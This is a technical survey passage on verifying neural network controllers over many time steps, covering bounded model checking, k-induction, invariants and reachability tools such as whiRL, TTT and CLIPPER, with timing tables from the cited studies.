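Three conditions describe a controlled system: I(x) holds if x is a possible starting state, T(x, x′) holds if the system can move from x to x′ in one step, and B(x) holds if x is a bad state. T covers both the network's decision and the environment's response, so writing it out takes one copy of the network. Bounded model checking looks for a run of k steps from a starting state to a bad one:

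I(x0) ∧ T(x0, x1) ∧ … ∧ T(xk−1, xk) ∧ B(xk)

Here ∧ means "and". Any states the verifier finds that satisfy the formula form a counterexample. If no such states exist, the system is never in a bad state at exactly step k. To cover every step up to k, engineers replace the last term with B(x0) ∨ … ∨ B(xk).

Hosseini and colleagues show that the formula grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the computation needed to solve it can grow much faster. A controller with 50 unstable neurons at each step has 500 over ten steps, which raises the number of possible phase combinations from 2^50 to 2^500.

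The two-neuron network can serve as a controller with a delay. The state consists of x1 and x2, both between −1 and 1, and each step changes them as follows:

x1′ = x2, x2′ = y/4

The value in x2 is a command that takes effect one step later. A state is bad if x1 is above 0.5. Suppose x1 starts between −0.3 and 0.3, and x2 between −0.8 and 0.8. The starting states are all safe, but x1 can be 0.8 after one step. After two steps, x1 equals a quarter of the first output. That output is at most 1.1, so x1 is at most 0.275. After three steps, x1 is at most 0.4. A query that checks only step 2 or only step 3 therefore returns "safe", although the system can fail at step 1.

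A loop over k = 0, 1, 2, ... finds this failure at k = 1 and stops. It always finds the shortest violation first, which makes the counterexample easier to inspect. It also keeps the results for every depth it has finished, so if the query for step 9 times out, engineers still have answers for steps 0 to 8. A single query at k covers only the steps that its formula encodes. Even when the formula encodes all steps up to k, the verifier may return a longer run than necessary, and a timeout leaves every step undecided.

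Most of the formula for k also appears in the formula for k + 1, so a verifier can add one more copy of T instead of starting again. The neuron ranges for the first k steps remain valid, because they depend on the starting states and not on which states are bad. After a "safe" answer at step k, the verifier can also assume that xk is safe.

A conflict found by the query at k is not always safe to reuse at k + 1. It may show only that no run with certain phases is in a bad state at step k, and a run with the same phases may still be in a bad state at step k + 1. A conflict is safe to reuse if it rules out phases that no run can produce. The SAT solvers described earlier can distinguish the two kinds of conflict by treating B(xk) as a temporary assumption.

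### The cost of a loop over k

Hosseini and colleagues measured how much computation each step takes on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft descends through unpredictable wind. The controller is a recurrent network (one with a memory that it updates at each step) with two layers of 32 neurons. One property requires the craft's tilt to be below π/30 (6 degrees) after exactly t steps.

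They compared three methods. RNSVerify, an older tool, rewrites the recurrent network as an ordinary one that becomes very large as the number of steps grows. The plain mixed-integer program encodes the recurrent layers directly. Their full method first computes neuron ranges forward through time. If these do not prove the property, it uses them to fix the phases of stable neurons and then solves the mixed-integer program. The times are in seconds, with a limit of 10,000 per query.

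| Step | RNSVerify | Plain mixed-integer program | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 195.3 | 12.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1,728.7 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | timeout | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 7 | timeout | 147.6 | 100.7 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 9 | timeout | 776.0 | 234.8 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |
| Sum of finished steps | 11,009.8 | 2,915.1 | 1,082.2 |
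| Sum divided by last finished step | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

With the full method, running all ten queries takes 2.7 times as long as running only the last one. With RNSVerify, the five queries that finished together take only 1.3 times as long as the fifth alone.

The ratio depends on how fast the cost rises. Suppose each query costs r times as much as the one before, and the last costs C. The total is then

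C · (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + …) ≤ C · r/(r − 1)

If the query time doubles at each step, the whole loop takes at most twice as long as its final query. The limit is three times if the query time grows by half at each step, and 1.25 times if it grows fivefold. RNSVerify's times grew by a factor of about 4.4 per step on average, which gives a limit of 1.3. The plain program's times grew by a factor of 1.8, which gives a limit of 2.2, and the full method's grew by a factor of 1.5 from step 4 onwards, which gives a limit of 3.0. The measured ratios of total time to final query time are close to these limits.

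The loop therefore adds relatively little time when long horizons take much longer to verify than short ones. It adds relatively more when the time grows linearly: if the first query took one second and each later query took one second longer than the one before, ten queries would take 5.5 times as long as the tenth alone. However, it seems common for the time to multiply by a roughly constant factor at each step. In another experiment by Hosseini and colleagues, with two or four agents moving towards landmarks, the time grew almost exponentially over horizons up to nine steps.

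The figure of 2.7 compares two different guarantees, because each query concerns exactly step t. If all ten answers are "safe", the loop has proved that the tilt stays below the limit at every step from 1 to 10. The query that took 396 seconds covers only step 10. One query could cover all ten steps, but Hosseini and colleagues did not time such a query on Lunar Lander. It would have to rule out a violation at each step, so the figure may be lower than 2.7 when the loop is compared with a single query that gives the same guarantee.

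They also ran the full method for tilt limits of π/20 and π/10, which took 1,589 and 1,250 seconds over the ten steps. Monotonicity could have saved some of this work because the tilt limit is an output threshold, so at any step the answer at π/20 also determines the answer at one of the other two limits.

### k-induction

If the system is safe, a loop that only runs bounded checks never ends, because there is always a longer horizon to check. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every property when the horizon is not fixed, even for systems built from linear pieces. For many systems, a loop over the number of time steps k can still prove a property for every horizon.

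One way to get such a proof is k-induction, which needs two results. The base case is an ordinary bounded check that the first k states of every run are safe. The induction step is a check that k safe states in a row never lead to a bad one. The verifier looks for a solution to

T(x0, x1) ∧ … ∧ T(xk−1, xk) ∧ ¬B(x0) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xk−1) ∧ B(xk)

If no k consecutive safe states can be followed by an unsafe state, the system is safe forever, because the base case shows that the first k states are safe and every later state follows k safe ones.

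The formula for the induction step does not contain I, so its runs may begin in any state, including one that the real system never reaches. A solution that begins in such a state does not show that the system is unsafe. Raising k often helps, because a solution must then pass through more safe states before reaching an unsafe one.

For example, suppose x1 and x2 in the delayed controller both start between −0.3 and 0.3. With k = 1, the induction step fails because the safe state (0, 1) leads to the bad state (1, 0.25), even though the system never reaches (0, 1) from these starting states. With k = 2, the induction step succeeds, because x1 can exceed 0.5 after two steps only if the first output exceeds 2, which no state between −1 and 1 can produce. The first two states are also safe, since x1 is at most 0.3 in both, so two steps of unrolling are enough to prove safety at every horizon.

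Raising k does not always make the induction step succeed. If the system can cycle among unreachable safe states for any number of steps and then enter a bad state, the induction step fails for every k.

### k-induction on trained controllers

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, a tool that alternates between bounded checks and k-induction. For each k, it first searches for a violation reachable within k steps, then tries the induction step. If neither settles the property, it raises k by one. It sends both kinds of query to Marabou, an ordinary neural network verifier. Its predecessor, whiRL 1.0, ran only the bounded checks, so it could find violations but could not prove safety over long runs.

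The tool can also prove that something good eventually happens. It looks for k consecutive states that are not good, starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, any k consecutive states in a run include a good state.

Amir and colleagues proved two properties of this kind for Aurora, a network that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. Aurora has 30 inputs (three statistics for each of its last ten decisions) and one hidden layer of 48 neurons. The first property is that under persistently excellent conditions, Aurora raises the sending rate at least once in every two decisions. The proof used k = 2 and took a few seconds. The second is that under persistently poor conditions, it lowers the rate at least once in every five decisions. This proof needed k = 5, and its query took about four and a half hours. The properties differ, so the larger k does not account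 for all of the extra time, but five copies of even this small network were close to the practical limit.

Each input to Aurora contains nine of the ten observations in the previous input. The tool adds this overlap to the formula as equations between the copies, which rules out many impossible runs.

Pensieve chooses the resolution of streamed video. One property requires that under poor network conditions, it lowers the resolution before the download ends. The verifier whiRL 1.0 found no violation of this property but could not prove it. With k = 1, whiRL 2.0 proved it in about 20 minutes, assuming that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

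The third system, DeepRM, assigns computing jobs to machines, and Amir and colleagues did not need induction for it. They let the inputs for current resource use take any value and proved within seconds that, if all five jobs in the queue are identical, DeepRM always prefers starting the second job to waiting. It does so even when no resources are free and it should wait. The proof shows that DeepRM makes this mistake in every such state, while a counterexample to the requirement that it wait would have shown only one instance.

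Finding a property that a controller satisfies can require a search over another bound. Aurora should never lower its rate under excellent conditions, but earlier work had shown that it sometimes does. Amir and colleagues used bisection to find a limit on how much it can lower its rate in one step. The search took a few seconds. The queries cover every input that matches these conditions, so the limit applies at any point in a run.

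*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) combines both kinds of search in a tool called Reinfier. The tool offers bounded checks and k-induction, and can search for "breakpoints", the values of a number in the property at which the verifier's answer changes. When the verifier finds a counterexample during a bisection, the search continues from the value in that counterexample, much like the search for critical radii that uses each counterexample's distance. With several unknown numbers, Reinfier steps through values for all but one and bisects the last.

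Yang and colleagues use the breakpoints during training. In their example, a controller's output should stay above 0, but at first the verifier can prove only that it stays above −5. If later training raises this bound to −2, the controller has improved, although a fixed-bound query at 0 would return the same answer both times. Reinfier can also step through a number's whole range and count the breakpoints. If there is more than one, the property is not monotone in that number, so plain bisection could miss some of the changes.

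### Searching for the first k that works

A spacecraft-docking controller shows why engineers may need a different number of steps, k, in different parts of the state space. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove that the craft eventually moves towards its target. They could not require the distance to shrink at every step, because the craft may first have to turn round. Instead, they required that after k steps either the distance or the speed is lower by at least a fixed amount. Speed cannot fall below zero, so at some point the distance has to shrink.

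The program divides the states into regions. For each region, it tries values of k from 1 up to 20 in order and stops at the first for which Marabou proves the requirement. If the queries time out, it splits the region. The program ended with 71 regions and proved the requirement in all of them, with k ranging from 1 to 12 and a median of 3.

A single query at k = 12 could not safely replace this loop. The requirement applies only to step k, so it may hold at k = 3 and fail at k = 12. The loop searches for the first k that succeeds, and a failure at one k does not determine the result at the next.

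The median region took 1.76 seconds, but the average was 194 seconds and the slowest took 4,296, so a small number of regions accounted for most of the total time of about 3.8 hours. Regions near the target tended to be the hardest.

The method did not work on the original controller, which had two layers of 256 neurons. In many regions, Marabou found counterexamples at every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. In one counterexample, the craft drifted away from the target for many steps before turning back. They reduced the layers to 20 neurons, changed the rewards to favour direct approaches, and retrained the controller. Even then, the proof shows only that the craft eventually moves towards the target. To prove that it arrives, they would also have to show that it keeps getting closer once it starts to approach, which they leave to future work.

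### Invariants and lassos

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system can never leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system is safe forever. Hosseini and colleagues look for invariants from two directions in the same loop over k.

The loop builds the smallest invariant by taking the starting states and adding the states that the system can reach after one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. In the delayed controller that starts with x1 and x2 between −0.3 and 0.3, the first step adds nothing new, because x1 is still between −0.3 and 0.3 and x2 is between 0 and 0.15. The starting box is therefore already an invariant.

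The other direction begins with all possible states, including unreachable ones, and computes where the system could be after one step, two steps and so on. If all the states left after some step are safe, the system is safe from that step on, and bounded checks cover the earlier steps. In the example this takes two steps. Starting from anywhere between −1 and 1, x2 is at most 0.5 after one step, and x1 is at most 0.5 after two.

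A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, which shows that the system could repeat the same loop forever and never reach it. In the delayed controller, (0, 0) leads back to (0, 0), and this lasso disproves the claim that x1 always eventually rises above 0.1. If the network has a memory, the memory must also return to its earlier value, because otherwise the network might produce a different output the second time.

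Both visits to the repeated state must belong to the same run, and an implementation should check this. The pseudocode in Hosseini and colleagues tests only whether the states reachable at one step overlap with those reachable at an earlier step, which is not enough. For example, a countdown that may start at 3 or 2 can be at 2 both at the start and after one step, but these visits belong to different runs, and both runs end at 0.

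The table shows what each method can contribute, although none of them is certain to succeed.

| Method | "Always safe" | "Eventually reaches the goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded check | Can disprove it with a run that fails | Can prove it if every run reaches the goal within k steps |
| k-induction | Can prove it, together with bounded checks | Can prove it if no k states in a row miss the goal |
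| Invariant | Can prove it if the set contains only safe states | Can disprove it if the set contains no goal state |
| Lasso | Cannot settle it | Can disprove it with a run that repeats |

The methods also differ in how much precision they need. An invariant may include states that the system never reaches, so approximate neuron ranges are enough for a proof. A lasso must be a real run, so finding one requires an exact method such as mixed-integer programming. An apparent violation also needs an exact check, because approximate ranges may include bad states that the system cannot reach.

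### Results on Cart Pole

Hosseini and colleagues tested the search for invariants on Cart Pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The property requires the cart to stay within one unit of the centre and the pole's angle to stay within a limit forever. They tested three recurrent controllers with four angle limits, from π/40 (4.5 degrees) to π/10 (18 degrees), and searched to a depth of at most nine steps.

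The controller with two layers of 16 neurons was safe at all four limits. The search found an invariant at depth 1 or 2 each time, in 5 to 12 seconds. The controller with one layer of 16 neurons failed at all four limits, and each violation took less than three seconds to find.

The results for one layer of 32 neurons varied much more. At π/40, the search found an invariant at depth 3 in 41 seconds. At π/20 it went to depth 8 and took 7,571 seconds, and at π/30 and π/10 it reached depth 9 and timed out. This controller has as many recurrent neurons as the one with two layers of 16, so the number of neurons does not explain the difference. The running time depends more on whether a suitable invariant exists at a small depth.

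As the property is written, a proof at π/40 also covers the three looser limits, so a search that began with the tightest limit could have stopped after 41 seconds. However, some results are inconsistent with this ordering. Any run that breaks a looser limit also breaks a tighter one, yet the controller with one layer of 16 neurons reportedly broke the looser limits at step 1 and the π/40 limit at step 2. The runs may have differed in more than the limit, so the individual times should be treated with some caution.

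Checking whether a system eventually reaches a goal took longer. For a pendulum that should swing upright, Hosseini and colleagues searched up to 20 steps with three controllers and four definitions of "upright". Approximate ranges alone settled none of the 12 cases, and the search timed out in three of the four cases with the two-layer controller.

### Predicate abstraction against bounded checks

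Unrolling puts k copies of the network into one query. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, instead use many queries with one copy each. They group states by simple conditions, called predicates, such as "this variable is at least 7". For each pair of groups, a solver determines whether the controller can move the system from some state in one group to some state in the other. The search starts from the groups that contain starting states and follows all possible moves between groups. If it never reaches a group with a bad state, the controller is safe at every horizon, because the visited groups form an invariant.

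They compared this with a bounded check that adds one step at a time, giving each method 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The controllers had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons and made decisions in small planning problems. For each layer size in that order, the table gives the most steps the bounded check completed and the length of the shortest violation it found.

| Problem | Steps completed | Shortest violation |
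|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 12, 11, 7 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Blocksworld, 6 blocks | 6, 5, 4 | none found |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 5, 5, 4 | none found |
| Sliding tiles, ignoring move costs | 7, 3, 0 | 2, none found, none found |
| Sliding tiles, considering move costs | 3, 3, 0 | none found |
| Transport | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, none found |

The bounded check was useful for finding short violations. On Racetrack, it found the three-step crashes in 37 to 317 seconds. But where the controller was safe, it could only rule out violations in the first few steps. Larger networks also reduced the number of steps it could check. On Transport, with 32 neurons per layer, even a one-step violation took nearly six hours to find.

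Predicate abstraction proved the Blocksworld controllers safe without any limit on the number of steps. On sliding tiles, it proved safety for 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states. On Racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state from every other, which left the problem no simpler. Racetrack is small enough that checking every reachable state took less than a second.

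Vinzent and colleagues supplied the predicates by hand. If there are too few, a group mixes very different states and the program follows moves that the real system cannot make, but adding too many makes the number of groups grow very quickly. On Blocksworld, the best set of predicates described everything except the cost of moving each block, which has no effect on safety.

The difference in solvers also partly explains the comparison's results. The bounded check used Z3, a general-purpose solver, while the best versions of predicate abstraction used Marabou, which is designed for neural networks. When Vinzent and colleagues ran predicate abstraction with Z3 alone, it hardly ever finished. A bounded check built on Marabou might therefore have reached longer horizons, although its queries would still have needed one copy of the network per step.

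### One step of the network and a proof by hand

People can also work out the invariant themselves and leave only one fixed-bound query to the verifier. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) do this in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. They use Vehicle, a language that passes a network's verified property to a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs). They note that tools for computing reachable states automatically usually cover only a limited number of steps.

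In their main example, a network steers a car in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per step, and the sensor's error is at most 0.25. The network reads the latest sensor value s′ and the previous one s, and outputs a change in velocity, u. The verifier has to prove one property of the network: if both readings are within 3.25 of the centre of the road, then

|u + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

A short calculation shows why this is enough. Let d be the car's position plus its velocity plus the wind, which is where the car would be after the next step if the wind did not change. Suppose d is less than 2 from the centre. The wind can add at most 1, so the car's next position is within 3 of the centre and the next sensor reading within 3.25. The network's property therefore applies. Substituting it into the equations of motion gives

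new d = e − 2e′ + (u + 2s′ − s)

where e and e′ are the previous and latest sensor errors. The right-hand side is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 2 in size, so d is again less than 2 from the centre. The same argument applies at every later step, and the car never gets more than 3 from the centre.

Daggitt and colleagues completed the proof of safety at every horizon in four different theorem provers, and used the same approach in one of those provers for a medical device that changes continuously instead of in steps. In each case, the verifier handles a single copy of the network, however long the system runs. But someone has to find a property that the network can satisfy and that is strong enough for the proof. If the network satisfied the inequality only with 1.5 in place of 1.25, the calculation would give 2.25 instead of 2, and this proof would fail, although the car might still be safe.

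## Computing reachable states step by step or over the whole horizon

A verifier can also compute the reachable set at each step and check whether it contains a bad state. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so most tools compute a simpler set that contains it, such as a box. If this larger set contains no bad state, the system is safe at that step. If it does, the answer is "unknown", because the real system may never reach that state.

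Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, distinguish two ways of computing reachable sets. A step-by-step computation, which control engineers call "concrete" reachability, finds the set for step t + 1 from the stored set for step t, using one copy of the network and its environment. A whole-horizon computation, which they call "symbolic" reachability, finds the same set from the starting states, using t + 1 copies.

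Extending a step-by-step computation by one step, say from 20 to 21, takes one more copy, however long the horizon is. The run to step 20 also gives the sets for steps 1 to 19, so finding the first step with a possible failure takes no extra work. Computing each of the same 20 sets directly from the starting states takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 copies in total, and the time can grow much faster than the number of copies, as it did for the unrolled queries in the previous section. Going step by step is less accurate, though, because any error in a stored set carries over into every later one.

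### How errors accumulate

Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with the small recurrent network from the first section, whose output z has to stay at or below 2. At each step, the network reads new values of x1 and x2, both between 0 and 1, and computes

y1 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), new z = ReLU(y1 − y2 + old z)

The output starts at 0. Interval propagation gives y1 the range from 0 to 1 and y2 the range from 0 to 2, so y1 − y2 appears to be as large as 1. The output can then rise by 1 at every step, which produces the upper limits of 1, 2 and 3 and makes the proof fail at the third step. (One passage in the paper misprints the required limit as 3.)

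The difference y1 − y2 equals −2·x1 if x2 is at least x1, and −(x1 + x2) otherwise. It is never positive, so the exact output is 0 at every step. The intervals include positive values because they treat y1 and y2 as independent, as they did with h1 and h2 in the two-neuron network.

This error arises within a single step, and the network's memory carries it into later steps. Hosseini and colleagues remove it by computing all three steps together exactly, but computing each step exactly in turn would also work. The first step gives z = 0, and repeating the computation from there gives 0 at every later step, using only one copy of the network at a time.

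The shape used to store the set can also cause errors, even if each step is computed exactly. Suppose a system rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, and starts anywhere in a square of half-width 1. After one step, the true set is a square standing on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it has a half-width of √2, or about 1.41. The next step starts from this box, including corners that the system cannot reach, and ends with a box of half-width 2, although the true set is the original square again. After eight steps, a full turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the true set.

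Computing both steps at once would combine the two rotations into a single 90-degree rotation and return the correct square. Sidrane and Tumova call this kind of growth by its established name, the "wrapping effect".

On real controllers, simple ranges can become useless within a few steps. In the Lunar Lander experiment from the previous section, range propagation alone settled only the first two or three steps, depending on the tilt limit.

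### Storing the exact set

A step-by-step computation accumulates no error if the stored sets are exact. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* computes exact sets for systems with two state variables and a linear model of the environment. The method divides the states into polygons inside which the network is linear. It finds where each polygon goes in one step by moving only the polygon's corners. The resulting polygons together form the exact reachable set, and the next step starts from them.

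The method can reuse much of its work between steps. It can divide the safe states into polygons once and use the same division at every step. It can also ignore states that an earlier step covered. If one step from any starting state always leads to a starting state, the starting states form an invariant and the method can stop.

The experiments also left out starting states from which one step was certain to lead back into the starting set. The shortest failing run can't begin at such a state, because dropping its first step would give a shorter failing run.

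Reluplex, used for comparison, needs a separate query for each horizon and repeats the work on earlier steps each time. Within one hour, computing exact sets covered 25 steps of a quadcopter controller and 13 of a satellite controller, while Reluplex covered 6 and 4. For the pendulum that failed at step 51, Reluplex covered only two steps.

Reuse explains only part of the difference. Reluplex also had to divide the unsafe states into several convex regions and check each separately, because these states surround the safe ones. The polygon-based approach would probably be much harder to apply to systems with more state variables, where the polygons become many-sided solids.

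### Choosing longer steps with a time budget

Sidrane and Tumova store boxes but compute some of them over several steps at once. Earlier work had chosen these longer steps by hand. Their algorithm, TTT, chooses them automatically from a time budget:

1. It computes the box for step 1 from the starting states, then the box for step 2 from the starting states with two copies of the system, then the box for step 3 with three copies, and so on.
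2. After each box, it updates its estimate of the time per copy, using the slowest query so far. If the remaining budget is larger than this time multiplied by the full horizon, it tries a query that is one step longer.
3. Otherwise, it covers the remaining steps in jumps of roughly equal length, none longer than the longest query so far. Each jump starts from the box at the end of the previous one.

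For example, if the horizon is 20 steps and the budget allows queries of up to six steps, TTT covers the last 14 steps in jumps of 5, 5 and 4. It restarts from a box only at steps 6, 11 and 16, whereas a step-by-step computation restarts from one at every step. The first six boxes are also the most accurate, which helps because early errors have the most time to grow.

Each query is a mixed-integer program that finds the smallest and largest possible value of each state variable. The program represents the ReLU controller exactly and bounds the curved functions in the system's physics above and below with straight-line pieces.

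Sidrane and Tumova tested TTT on a pendulum, on TORA (a standard control problem in which a rotating weight steadies an oscillating cart) and on a car with two controllers. The table shows the results for the car controllers, which have one layer of 100 or 200 neurons. "Excess volume" is the total volume of the computed boxes divided by that of the smallest boxes around a million sampled states, so 1 would be ideal.

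| Method | Time, 100 neurons | Excess volume, 100 neurons | Time, 200 neurons | Excess volume, 200 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 10.3 s | 37.7 | 11.1 s | 37.9 |
| Longer steps chosen by hand | 400 s | 4.90 | 378 s | 5.29 |
| TTT | 117 s | 3.89 | 131 s | 4.43 |

TTT took 11 to 12 times as long as the step-by-step computation and reduced the volume by a factor of about nine. Volume multiplies the errors in all the state variables, so it makes the difference look larger than width does. By total width, the step-by-step boxes were 1.9 times too large and TTT's 1.3 times. Whether the improvement is worth the extra time depends on how close the bad states are.

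TTT was also faster than the hand-chosen mixture, by 71% and 65% on the two car controllers, 21% on the pendulum and 24% on TORA, and its errors were smaller or about the same. But Sidrane and Tumova ran TTT with several budgets and picked a favourable run for each comparison, so someone who has to set one budget in advance may gain less. On the other hand, the times for the hand-chosen mixture leave out the measurements used to choose it.

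A larger budget usually gives smaller boxes. TTT can exceed its budget because it assumes time grows in proportion to the number of copies. With unlimited time, it would never jump and would compute every box from the starting states, which gives the tightest result the underlying method can produce.

### Splitting the horizon into phases during training

A whole-horizon computation is sometimes too large and has to be broken up. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses a verifier's boxes to train controllers, with a second network that models how the vehicle moves. The training program has to trace each box back through every copy of both networks to calculate how to improve the controller, and over long horizons this takes more memory than a typical graphics processor has.

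Wu and colleagues therefore divide the horizon into phases. The verifier computes the box at the end of the first phase, uses it as the starting set for the second, and so on. The training program then only has to trace the last phase, whose size does not depend on the full horizon. They call this "incremental verification", although they don't search for a bound or compare two versions of a network.

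The table gives the time for 20 rounds of training on one region of starting states.

| System | 5 steps, phases | 5 steps, whole | 20 steps, phases | 20 steps, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 24.8 s | 185.5 s |
| Vehicle avoidance | 14.0 s | 14.1 s | 25.5 s | 187.1 s |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | 8.4 s | 8.8 s | 19.6 s | 152.1 s |

The phases made almost no difference to training time at 5 steps, but made training more than seven times as fast at 20 steps. Going from 5 steps to 20 multiplied training time by 13 to 19 without phases and by less than three with them.

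Restarting from a box should make the later boxes larger, as it does in TTT. This matters less during training, because the program penalises the controller whenever a box overlaps the bad states. The controller can therefore learn behaviour the coarser method can verify.

Training also makes it harder to extend the horizon one step at a time, because a proof for step 9 may no longer hold once training for step 10 has changed the controller. Wu and colleagues therefore store the regions of starting states that came close to failing at earlier steps and include them in later training.

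Their controllers were provably safe for 80 steps of lane following, 50 steps of each of three avoidance tasks and 15 steps of flying a quadrotor in three dimensions. Five other training methods produced controllers that the verifier could prove safe for at most 4 to 14 steps, depending on the task. The phases are only one part of the training method, which also used several controllers for different starting states in the harder tasks. In lane following, the longer proof came with a lower average reward, 214 compared with 383 for the best alternative. The proofs rely on a network that models the vehicle, so they are only as reliable as that model.

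### Branch and bound over the whole loop

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which runs branch and bound on the whole unrolled loop. By default, CLIPPER computes boxes step by step. If a box fails the check, CLIPPER computes a tighter one for that step over the whole horizon.

The whole-horizon computation uses the boxes from the step-by-step computation. To enclose a curved function between straight lines, CLIPPER needs the range of the function's inputs, which the boxes provide for every step. CLIPPER then computes how each later state depends on the starting state and on any disturbances along the way. This preserves relations between variables and between steps that the boxes discard.

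If the result is still too coarse, CLIPPER can split on a neuron or on a state variable at any step. For example, it can separate runs in which a vehicle points left at step 15 from those in which it points right. It then computes separate boxes for each case from that step onwards. An ordinary verifier that splits the input region can divide only the starting states.

Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER on two benchmarks with a limit of 96 cases, first splitting only the starting states and then allowing splits at later steps too. When CLIPPER could also split at later steps, the final sets were 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume, but the runs took 25% and 15% longer. Splitting only the starting states might have closed some of the gap if given the same amount of time.

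They then compared CLIPPER with other tools on 12 benchmarks from a 2025 competition for systems with neural network controllers. The table shows the time in seconds for the six benchmarks on which CLIPPER proved the requirements. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify use mixed-integer programs, and OVERTVerify comes from the earlier work that TTT extends.

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
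|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111.0 | 60.4 |
| TORA | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 562.0 | 984.0 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 16,348.0 | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | unsupported | unsupported | inconclusive |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | unsupported | unsupported | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | unsupported | unsupported | 7.4 |

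No tool could prove the requirements for a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 steps or for a docking spacecraft over 40 steps. In the other four benchmarks the requirements are false, so Akinwande and colleagues compared only how quickly each tool computed the reachable sets and how tight those sets were.

CLIPPER was 24 to more than 1,000 times as fast as the mixed-integer tools on the three benchmarks in the table that those tools support. It computes estimates for many cases in parallel on a graphics processor, whereas the mixed-integer tools rely on a general-purpose solver. CLIPPER's speed makes whole-horizon computation much more practical than it would seem from the mixed-integer results alone.

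CORA was 3 to 14 times as fast as CLIPPER on the unicycle and navigation benchmarks, and its final sets were the smallest on six of the 12 benchmarks. CORA stores sets as zonotopes, shapes whose sides can point in many directions, while CLIPPER reports boxes. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA does better when a vehicle turns, since the reachable set turns with it. In the example of the rotating square, a zonotope can represent the tilted square exactly, so a step-by-step computation would add no error. A better shape can therefore reduce error without computing over more steps at once.

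CORA, which uses zonotopes, gave no conclusive result on attitude control or on an airplane with 12 state variables, while CLIPPER handled both. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CORA's inconclusive results to how its computation grows with the number of state variables and the size of the network.

### When the error stops growing

In some systems, each step shrinks old errors enough to offset the new ones. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) analyses this for a small linear classifier that reads a comment one word at a time and labels it toxic or harmless. The horizon is the number of words, and an attacker may slightly change the numbers that represent each word.

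Let r be the half-width of the box around the classifier's state. Each new word adds at most b to it, and each step multiplies the old half-width by at most a, the largest row sum of absolute weights in the matrix that updates the state. Then

new r ≤ a · (old r) + b

If a is less than 1, the half-width never exceeds b/(1 − a), however long the comment is. This property is called contraction.

The recurrent network from Hosseini and colleagues has a = 1 and b = 1, so its upper limits are 1, 2 and 3. If it halved the old output before adding it, the limits would be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, always below 2. Interval propagation would then prove "at most 2" at every horizon, although it would still overestimate each step.

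The width can stay bounded even when a is 1 or more, and the step-by-step boxes can be inexact for linear systems, contrary to what Thapliyal states. If x1 becomes twice the old x2 plus a new input, and x2 depends only on the new input, then a = 2 but the boxes stop growing after two steps. The rotating square is a linear system with a = √2, and its boxes keep growing although the true set does not. A value of a above 1 may therefore reflect a weakness of the boxes rather than of the classifier. For a linear classifier, engineers can avoid the problem by computing the exact whole-horizon range of the output, which is easy to do.

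A training penalty kept *a* at 0.999 in one classifier, while *a* was 1.091 in another trained without the penalty. Thapliyal measured the certified share, the proportion of correctly classified comments whose label provably stays the same under any allowed change. With the penalty, this share fell from 99.6% at 4 words to 62.9% at 64 words, then levelled off up to 128 words.

Contraction should make the share level off eventually, but it does not explain why this happened at 64 words. With a = 0.999, the upper limit on the half-width after 64 steps is only about 6% of its final value, so it would still be rising almost steadily. The certified share for the classifier without the penalty also levelled off, at 42.1%, although in another experiment in the paper it fell to zero by 32 words. A simpler explanation may be that the classifiers accepted at most 64 words, so longer horizons may have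 added no input.

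## Which tools run which mode

Most neural network verifiers check one fixed bound per run, so engineers who want to find the critical bound ε* usually need a second program that calls the verifier repeatedly. Only a few tools do this search themselves.

### What verifiers accept and return

All thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, take one network, one property and one time limit per run. This interface has no option for requesting a search over bounds.

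Each new radius therefore needs its own property file. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the file sets a lower and an upper limit for each, so up to 1,568 numbers change. A short script can write the new file almost instantly, but nothing in the file links it to the previous one.

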